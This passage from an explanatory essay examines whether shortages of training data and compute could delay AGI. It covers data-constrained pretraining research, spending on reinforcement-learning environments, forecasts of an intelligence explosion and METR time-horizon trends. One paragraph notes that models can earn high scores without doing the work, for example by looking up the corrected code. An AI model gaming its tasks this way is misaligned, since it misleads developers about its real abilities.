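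Training compute gives a second estimate of when text will run out. As of July 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the amount at which it expects text to run out. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would grow a hundredfold in nearly three years, reaching the limit in 2029. With fivefold overtraining, the limit falls to about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, which developers would reach in early 2028. Both dates fall within Epoch's 2024 range. Researchers still rely on that projection. For example, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to motivate methods for getting more out of scarce text.

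Training sets could also grow faster than this. Epoch AI's page on dataset trends gives a growth rate of 3.7 times a year for language models, well above the 2.4 in the 2024 paper. The disclosed figures for 2025 and 2026 don't show growth close to that rate.

### From web pages to paid experts

As web text got scarcer, companies began to spend heavily on scored tasks for reinforcement learning, which hardly exist on the web. These tasks need a setting in which the model can act, which developers call an environment. It might be a copy of a travel website, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a certain city, or a software project with a bug to fix.

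Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments, and published the results in Epoch AI's newsletter. A single task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned figures around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights cost four or five times more. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks.

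Good tasks are hard to make in large numbers. A model may get a high score without doing the work, for example by looking up the corrected version of the software it is supposed to fix, and builders need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. A task also can't be too hard or too easy, because the model learns by comparing its successful attempts with its failures and needs some of each. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent at the start, and one would discard a task once the rate reached about 70 per cent.

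The interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage. For instance, a company has to check that its expert contractors aren't just using an LLM. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality kept the firm from earning more.

The supply of tasks can therefore keep growing as long as companies are willing to pay and can organise the work. They could pay much more. When Barber and Denain were writing, OpenAI was expected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, many times what any company was spending on environments. Bad tasks also waste compute. By one estimate, training on a single task uses about $2,400 of compute, more than most tasks cost to make.

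### The case for a much larger effort

The AI researcher Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), argues that companies should treat data as they treat computing power, which they are spending trillions of dollars to expand. He calls the internet a one-time subsidy, because people spent decades writing for their own reasons and AI companies got the result almost free. He thinks this supply is nearly used up, and that hard tasks for reinforcement learning are running short too.

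DePue estimates that AI companies pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and expects the figure to pass $100 billion by 2030, which would mean nearly doubling every year. He argues that data and compute matter equally, so spending on them should become more equal. The forecast could fail if cheaper methods appear or if investors lose patience.

He worries most about gaps in what the data covers. Much of what people know about their jobs exists only in company files or in their heads. He thinks current methods could automate most knowledge work if companies had the data, and that models would be as good at accounting as they are at programming if developers had collected comparable data. He suggests starting by listing what is missing, working out what the models of 2030 will still do badly, and collecting the data for it now. He also wants companies to license private archives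 and persuade important firms to stop deleting their records.

DePue says a language model may need the equivalent of hundreds of textbooks to learn what a person learns from one. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a sign that something is missing, while DePue thinks companies can afford the extra data, at least until somebody finds a more efficient method.

One reader replied that firms with valuable data have good reason to refuse to sell it, and that some publishers already regret selling theirs to OpenAI. He would prefer models that learn while working inside the company that owns the data, without passing anything back to the developer.

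Governments have started to treat data as a national resource. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that only 1.3 per cent of web content is in Chinese and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. DePue thinks China's government could organise data collection on that scale better than its rivals.

### Data shortages during an intelligence explosion

An AI that took over AI research might improve itself faster and faster, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. If each improvement needed a large new supply of data, the process might stall. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) concludes that data would slow the explosion but not stop it.

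The essay separates three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means too little data of a kind developers already have, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means the data covers the right skills but doesn't demonstrate them well enough. A shortage of coverage means the data leaves out some skills altogether. For example, a company might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

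The table gives Forethought's view of how each shortage would affect three successive phases of progress.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comes to match human AI researchers | Already reduces the gains from more pretraining | Already reduces the gains from more pretraining | Could cause a significant delay |
| AI rapidly improves AI | No significant effect | Some slowdown | Some slowdown, early on |
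| AI learns other jobs | Little delay | Little delay | Little delay |

The essay gives the least attention to the first phase, which matters most for whether AGI will be late. The web contains plenty of code but few examples of how a good researcher decides what to try next. If skills learned on one task continue to transfer poorly to others, developers may have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's job. Forethought says this might cause a significant delay but doesn't estimate how long.

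In the second phase, the amount of data matters little because better methods would drive the explosion, and these need less data for the same ability. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments. Forethought sees methods that work well only at larger scale as a possible obstacle, but classes this as a shortage of compute.

The quality of data is more of a problem than the quantity. So far, developers have improved their data largely by collecting examples of what skilled people can already do. An AI better than any person would have to make its own examples, by thinking for a long time about each one or by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought expects this to be harder, though perhaps not by much, since data in many fields is already close to the level of human experts and progress in those fields may not have slowed.

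The coverage problem in this phase comes from the AI's own inventions. Current models have learned a great deal about the transformer from the millions of articles, tutorials and programs people have written about it, but nobody will have written about a method an AI has just invented. An AI that had just caught up with human researchers could fall behind them again on its own new methods, until it got better at learning from a few examples or wrote enough training material for itself.

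Forethought argues that such handicaps lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still speed up. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 to 31.5 months, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. The argument holds only if the proportion stays roughly constant. If the multiplier instead doubled at each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every improvement would take 18 months and progress would not speed up. Nobody has data from beyond the human level to show which is more likely. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long.

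For the third phase, the essay assumes that the explosion has produced a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. The learning method behind AlphaZero works for both chess and Go, even though a network that has learned chess can't play Go, and Forethought expects a method developed on digital tasks to carry over similarly to other work. For each occupation, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share what makes them competitive, but Forethought argues that AI developers could pay them very well or train a separate AI for each company's exclusive use, and that firms in competitive industries couldn't hold out for long once a rival had agreed. It guesses that AI would learn most of the work in those industries within a year of the explosion.

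This is much faster than Ord's range of six months to 20 years for reaching senior-level work, and four months of recordings would contain few of the rare events he has in mind.

### Years of delay, or decades

None of these sources estimates the total delay that data shortages might cause, but the partial figures are all under ten years. Private text would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. If the text did run out and nobody found a better method, developers could still train larger models on the same amount of data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would allow three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau. Forethought's doubling would lengthen a one-year intelligence explosion to two years.

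The record so far also suggests that running short of data has a modest effect. Forethought notes that a shortage of good web text was a reason to expect slower progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it. Taken together, the evidence reasonably suggests a delay of a few years, mostly in the period before AI can do AI research, for which the estimates are weakest.

A data shortage would mean a wait of decades only if progress leveled off before AI could do that research, and expert-made tasks, synthetic data and more efficient learning all failed to restart it. That is possible, but the wait would then come from the lack of a better way to learn, which is Benson-Tilsen's argument about missing ideas.

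A data shortage would do even less to delay the kind of AI that Byrnes fears. People become competent adults with a tiny fraction of the text that an LLM needs, so existing data could be enough for an algorithm that learned as the brain does. Companies also stand to gain more from finding such an algorithm as data becomes more expensive.

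## Experiments on training with too little data

Epoch AI's estimate that text will last until about 2028 assumes that developers can train on the same text several times. Researchers can test this now by giving a small model very little text, using far more compute than usual to train it, and looking for ways to make it learn more from the same text.

### A formula for prediction error

These experiments measure a model's loss, its average error when it predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. A model with a loss of *L* is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^*L* equally likely tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to about 20 tokens, and a loss of 2 to about seven.

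*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives a formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that no model can get below, because the words so far rarely determine the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Researchers find the five constants by training many small models and fitting the formula to their losses. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model trained according to it.

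Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023) estimated *E* at 1.87, *A* at 521, *B* at 1,488 and both exponents at about 0.353 for one collection of web text. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the second and third terms are each about 0.35, so the loss is about 2.57. Ten times as much text would reduce the third term to 0.15. With only 20 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 2.22.

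### Counting repeated text

The Chinchilla law assumes that the model sees each token once. To find out what repetition is worth, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some of which went through their text up to 1,500 times. They assumed that each repeat teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the one before, and replaced *D* in the formula with

effective data = *U* × [1 + *R** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R**))].

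Here *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of repeats, one less than the number of passes. *R** is a constant, fitted to the experimental results, with a value of 15.4. While *R* is small, a repeated token counts for almost as much as a new one. As *R* grows, the effective data approaches a ceiling of 16.4 times the unique text.

| Passes through the text | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Average worth of each token read |
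|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 16% |

In one of their largest comparisons, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of an equally large model that had read 178 billion different tokens once. They could also replace up to half of the text with Python code without harming the model's results on ordinary language tasks.

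By this formula, Epoch's assumption that repetition stretches the supply three to five times corresponds to three to six passes. In the formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Its inventors knew of this flaw. In some of their runs the loss went back up, and they excluded the runs they could identify as harmed in this way from the fit.

### When more passes make a model worse

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Most of their models had only 200 million tokens to learn from.

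A model with 300 million parameters improved over the first passes through the data and then got worse. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The cause is overfitting, in which a model memorises details of the text it has read that don't help it predict new text.

Their first remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps increasing it. Developers commonly set its strength to 0.1, largely because earlier projects did, but the best setting for the larger models was 3.2. With the right setting for each size, larger models again did better than smaller ones. The estimated loss for an infinitely large model was 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 without the remedy.

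They also trained ensembles, which are groups of models trained on the same text but with different random starting values and the text in a different order. Averaging the models' predictions helps, probably because each model learns somewhat different patterns. Three models of 300 million parameters each, averaged together, had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, the estimated loss was 3.17. This reduces the uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of choosing among about 43 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 24.

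The ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. This figure is an extrapolation. It comes from extending one fitted curve to infinity and then fitting another curve to the results. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the ordinary method trained on 3.75 times as much text. Their best single model matched it at 2.09 times. The ordinary method already repeated its text, so these savings are in addition to those from repetition. If they held for the largest models, and training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a saving of 3.75 times would postpone the text shortage by about 18 months, and a saving of 5.17 times by a little under two years.

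Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. To avoid this, the researchers used the ensemble to generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the new text and the original. The single model kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

They also tried the methods on an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they trained further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for one model trained on 73 billion. But the eight copies used better settings than the model trained on more text, which kept the original ones. Better settings alone had raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent, so some of the apparent reduction in the data needed comes from tuning.

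### Other ways to prevent memorising

Weight decay is one kind of regularisation, the general name for methods that discourage a model from memorising. In May 2026, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added overfitting to the formula directly:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/[*U*(1 + *R*)]^β + *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*.

Repeated tokens now count in full in the third term, but each repeat also adds a penalty, which is larger when a big model is trained on little text. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty constant *P* by about 70 per cent.

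For 500 million tokens and a compute budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the 2023 formula gives an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data. A fuller version of the new formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the second was better, with an uncertainty equivalent to choosing among 17.7 tokens instead of 19.3.

Another proposal was to replace the usual training method with diffusion, in which a model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random places, so each pass over the same text is a different task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion models do better than ordinary ones when text is scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicted that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on the same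 trillion tokens about 1,100 times before it got worse. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that would take about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times as many as training GPT-4 took. But when the text is read only once, diffusion models need two to five times more of it than ordinary models.

In June 2026, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that most of the advantage came from a weak opponent. They gave models of 257 million parameters 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the figures were 3.48 and 3.42. (The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so they regard the two as comparable.)

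They then applied the useful part of diffusion training to an ordinary model by also training it to predict the next token from copies of the text with random words hidden. At 1.4 billion parameters, this reduced the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. Across datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. That gain is much smaller than those from weight decay and ensembles, but it adds to the gain from strong weight decay and doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished model.

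### Years of training for one model

Some of these savings need more time than developers would accept. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, October 2026) varied the batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes between adjustments of its parameters. Developers like large batches because many chips can share the work. But small batches work better when text is repeated, probably because the adjustments are noisier, which makes memorising harder. With a billion unique tokens, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the number of useful passes over the text from 8 to 20. Other changes, such as cutting the text into new sequences on each pass, raised it further to 32.

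Small batches mean many more adjustments, which have to happen one after another. Min extended the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Training it would require about 214 passes through the data and 340 million adjustments. At 2.1 seconds per adjustment, that would take 22.6 years on 6,144 NVIDIA H100 chips. Min calls this an extreme extrapolation, meant only as an illustration.

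This run is impractical because of the time it would take, not the compute. It would need about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, less than twice as many as the largest known training run. Spreading each adjustment over eight times as many chips might make the run 3.75 times faster, but it would still take six years. Larger batches would shorten it further but lose part of the benefit. A company that wants a new model every year could therefore use only some of the savings found in small experiments, unless someone discovers how to get the same effect from large batches. Min tried several ways of doing this, and none worked as clearly or consistently as the other changes.

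### Whether the savings shrink as models grow

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (July 2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis measured how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a new one. They found that the most repetition can add, as a multiple of the original text, falls as models get larger and as the amount of text per parameter rises, whereas the 2023 formula sets the same limit for every model. By their fit, if a model and its text both grow tenfold, the limit falls by about 60 per cent.

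They conclude that the popular advice to train for four passes over the data suits models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should use fewer passes. They also expect paraphrasing the data to stop helping at about 7 billion parameters. Both conclusions are extrapolations, since their largest model had 600 million parameters.

Kim and colleagues had predicted from their fitted curves that the savings would stay about the same with any amount of text. Both results can be right, because much of the saving Kim's team found came from ensembles, which Qin and colleagues didn't test. But for plain repetition, at least, Qin's result deserves more weight, because Qin's team varied the amount of text a thousandfold and Kim's team only eightfold.

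It suggests that Epoch may have overestimated the gain from repeating data. In the extreme case where repetition gained nothing for the largest models, the usable stock would be three to five times smaller than Epoch assumed, but the shortage would come only about 15 to 22 months sooner.

### Models that learn from model-written text

Developers can also have models write more text, but this risks model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models get worse. Suppose, for example, that a fact appears in one of every million documents, and a model that has learned these frequencies perfectly writes a million new ones. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on the second model's output. Rare knowledge disappears first, and mistakes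 also accumulate from one model to the next.

Kim and colleagues cite several papers from 2022 to 2024 that describe this decline, but they got the opposite result by keeping the real text. They had a model with 300 million parameters write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The student was much better than its teacher, and about as good as the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The teacher couldn't pass on facts it never learned. The student probably did better because it learned from the original text in its own way while also imitating the teacher, so it ended up resembling an ensemble of two models.

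The largest test of this idea on scarce text is from October 2026. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, started with 5 billion tokens of educational web pages and trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on the same pages. The rewriter turned the pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. To teach it to follow instructions for rewriting, they showed it 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, so only a little outside knowledge could get in.

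Models trained only on the original pages overfitted after more than three passes. At every model size, adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run without them. Rewrites helped more as compute increased. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 per cent with compute for three passes to 71 per cent with compute for 24. These budgets include the compute used to produce the rewrites.

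The same paper describes a model with 22 billion parameters, trained on text that was nearly one-third rewritten. It had a lower loss than a model of the same size trained only on natural text, which seems to contradict Qin's prediction that paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters. But this model had plenty of natural text, and the model that did the rewriting had trained on 11 trillion tokens from other sources, including code and mathematics that the web pages mostly lacked. Part of the gain may therefore have come from what the rewriter learned from those sources. Copying the rewriter can't explain all of it, though, since the new model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the rewriter did.

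These results suggest that a company can avoid collapse if it keeps its real text. But both teams tested only one round of training models on other models' output, and errors may take many rounds to build up. Keeping real text separate is also getting harder. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages collected before 2023 to limit model-written text in their supposedly natural documents, which isn't an option for anyone who wants newer pages.

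### From small runs to the largest models

All these experiments are tiny compared with commercial training.

| Experiments | Parameters | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 10 million to 8.7 billion | up to 178 billion |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million to 1.6 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 1 billion | 50 million to 6 billion |
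| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 to 400 million |
| Qin and colleagues | 14 to 600 million | 30 million to 30 billion |
| Min | 153 million to 1.5 billion | 333 million to 3 billion |
| Roberts and colleagues, scarce text | 550 million to 3 billion | 5 billion |

DeepSeek trained its 2026 model on more than 32 trillion tokens, over 6,000 times as many as Roberts and colleagues used for their scarce-text models. The largest of those models took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train, and the largest known training run took more than 200,000 times as many. Roberts and colleagues showed that a formula fitted to small runs can predict a larger one. Their forecast for the 22-billion-parameter model was within 1.1 per cent, but that run used only 33 times as much compute as the largest run used to make the forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*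 (2026) finds that the Chinchilla law's predictions get worse as the predicted run gets larger relative to the runs used to fit the law. Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether a fivefold saving at 200 million tokens is still fivefold at 30 trillion.

It is even less clear how the savings would affect the date of AGI, because a lower loss is very different from the abilities that Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen say LLMs lack. The small models are too weak to be tested for anything like those abilities. Models of this size score close to chance on mathematics and programming problems, so Qin and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. Kim's team used three fairly easy tests of science and everyday physical knowledge. The most striking gain in Xu and colleagues' results was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where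 their model's score rose from 45 to 55 per cent, when guessing would get 50.

The loss can also fall for mundane reasons. Xu's team looked at the tokens for which hiding words had helped their largest model most. In 63 per cent of these cases, the model was continuing a word or part of one, often after unusual names or messy web text. These better predictions are real progress at imitating text, but they are little evidence of whether a model could have a new idea. If Byrnes is right that imitation has a ceiling, learning more from each page lets a model reach that ceiling with less text but does not raise it.

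Even if the reported savings are accurate, they are small compared with the difference between LLMs and people. A fivefold saving would reduce the hundreds of textbooks in DePue's comparison to dozens. More easy gains may follow, because the methods behind this saving are mostly old ones that researchers used when all of deep learning was short of data and neglected once the web seemed to offer an unlimited supply. Even with those gains, Benson-Tilsen could still ask why a person needs only one book.

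## Projections of computing power and what a slowdown would delay

In 2020, when few people worried about running out of training text, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, using computing power alone. Her draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford them. Her median date was about 2050.

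### Brains as a yardstick

Nobody knew how much compute a transformative AI would need, so Cotra used brains as a guide. She put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person of 32 has lived for about a billion seconds, so their brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She placed several estimates between these for training a neural network comparable to the brain, based on how much more data networks need as they get larger. She weighted the estimates by how plausible she found them, which gave a probability distribution over the compute required. She then projected how much better algorithms would lower the requirement each year, and how much cheaper chips and bigger budgets would raise the amount of compute a developer could afford. Her forecast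 for each year was the probability that a developer could afford the required compute by then.

In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI would be transformative once it could automate AI research, a lower bar than she had first pictured, and that training on short tasks might be enough to reach it. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale.

Algorithms have since improved much faster than she assumed. In 2020 she expected them to halve the compute requirement every two to three years. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means it halved about every nine months. Over six years, Cotra's assumption gives an improvement of four to eight times, and the measured rate gives about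 270. (GPT-2 is a weak model, and the rate for the most advanced abilities could be different.)

Training compute has already passed the lowest of her yardsticks. GPT-4 used about 20 human lifetimes of compute and wasn't AGI. Greenblatt's guess for an early brain-like AI is a thousand lifetimes, or 10²⁷ operations, which is only twice the largest known training run. People who expect compute to delay AI therefore now argue mostly about whether compute can keep growing.

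### How long the growth can last

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |

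All five figures come from Epoch AI, with the data-centre record converted from a doubling every seven months. The growth rate in the last row limits the others. If the world's supply of new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a company can expand faster than that only by taking a larger share, which cannot exceed 100%. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that growth for new chips had been about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4. It found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

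Money is the easiest limit to check. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is close to $40 billion a year. If spending kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $2.5 trillion in 2029 and $10 trillion, about a third of the American economy, in 2030. So this growth can last three more years at the very most. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of the big cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

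Electricity is a looser limit so far. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon built it for Anthropic at a cost of about $35 billion, and it has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. If the computing power of the largest site kept doubling every seven months for three years, with chips no better than today's, that site would need about 39 gigawatts and cost over $1.2 trillion. Better chips would reduce both numbers, but one site can't keep growing at this rate for long.

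Chip production and construction have kept up better than many people expected. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled. Builders have beaten the data-centre record repeatedly since 2024. A shortage could still come later, since chip factories and power connections take years to build, but neither fact suggests that one has already begun.

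Training runs could also grow much larger on machines that already exist. The New Carlisle site has computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, the site could repeat the largest known training run in about three weeks. A hundred-day run there would be almost five times as large.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts from many countries, describes a slowdown or plateau in AI progress before 2030 as plausible and names energy and data as possible causes. It also considers it plausible that progress will continue at the same rate, or accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. To estimate how many years a compute shortage would delay AI progress, forecasters also need to estimate how much that progress depends on compute.

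### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

The most careful attempt to do this uses METR's time horizon as its measure of progress. METR times skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists on a set of software tasks and gives AI agents the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, because the agent has to succeed more often.

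A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, since agents are usually several times faster. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do half of every kind of two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike most work, the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would.

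From 2019 to 2025 the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months. Compute also grew exponentially over that period, so if it caused the growth in horizons, slower growth in compute should make horizons grow more slowly.

### A forecast with less compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple model of how a compute slowdown would affect AI time horizons. In this model, an AI's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. A company can therefore lengthen the horizon by spending more on training or by finding better algorithms.

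Their key assumption is that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. In symbols,

rate of improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *E* is the compute used for experiments. The constant β is greater than zero, which means that each proportional improvement gets harder as algorithms get better. To keep *A* growing at a steady rate, a company must keep increasing *E*. After a while the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio:

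growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*.

A slowdown in compute therefore has two effects. Training runs grow more slowly and, before long, algorithms improve more slowly too. If experiments and training each keep a constant share of the total, and horizons keep responding to effective compute as they have so far, then

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

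If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and its doubling time goes from 7 months to 14.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are the same and only the compute differs, so a graph of horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line. The line was roughly straight, though it flattened somewhat at the top. One slope, shared by every model family and test, accounted for 91 per cent of the remaining variation, or 95 per cent after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The researchers didn't regard the test as decisive, and it did not examine whether better algorithms require more experiments, the assumption that matters most.

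The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and then more slowly. If the old trend continued, AI would do month-long tasks with 50 per cent success in 2029, but the slowdown would delay this until 2033. For 80 per cent success, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the doublings they require come after it begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14. A milestone that is two doublings away when the slowdown begins arrives 14 months late, and one that is six doublings away arrives three and a half years late. AGI is presumably a long way past month-long software tasks, so on this model it would arrive more than four years late.

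### The latest measurements

Horizons have grown much faster than either version of the forecast predicted. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 196 days for the whole period. That month Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In March, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

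Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which falls between Cotra's two forecasts.

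A working month is about 167 hours, only two doublings from a working week. Those doublings would take until mid-2027 at the recent rate, or until early 2028 at the old rate of one every seven months. For month-long tasks to arrive as late as 2033, the horizon would have to double only about once every three years from now on, a tenth of the recent speed. Whitfill and colleagues called their scenario primarily illustrative, and its slowdown wasn't due until 2028. But progress has been so fast that month-long tasks may well arrive before the slowdown does.

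The exact horizons are uncertain. METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is a little over one doubling, or about four months at the recent rate. But the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

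Some doublings of the time horizon may be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could make some of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the fast growth since early 2025, when the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

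The gap between test tasks and ordinary work matters more for the forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates at 80 per cent success with data that OpenAI and Google released on the work the same models do inside those companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, ordinary research work would lag the tests by a year and a half at the recent doubling rate, or three years at the old one, and the lag would grow if the gap widened.

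### Better methods or more compute

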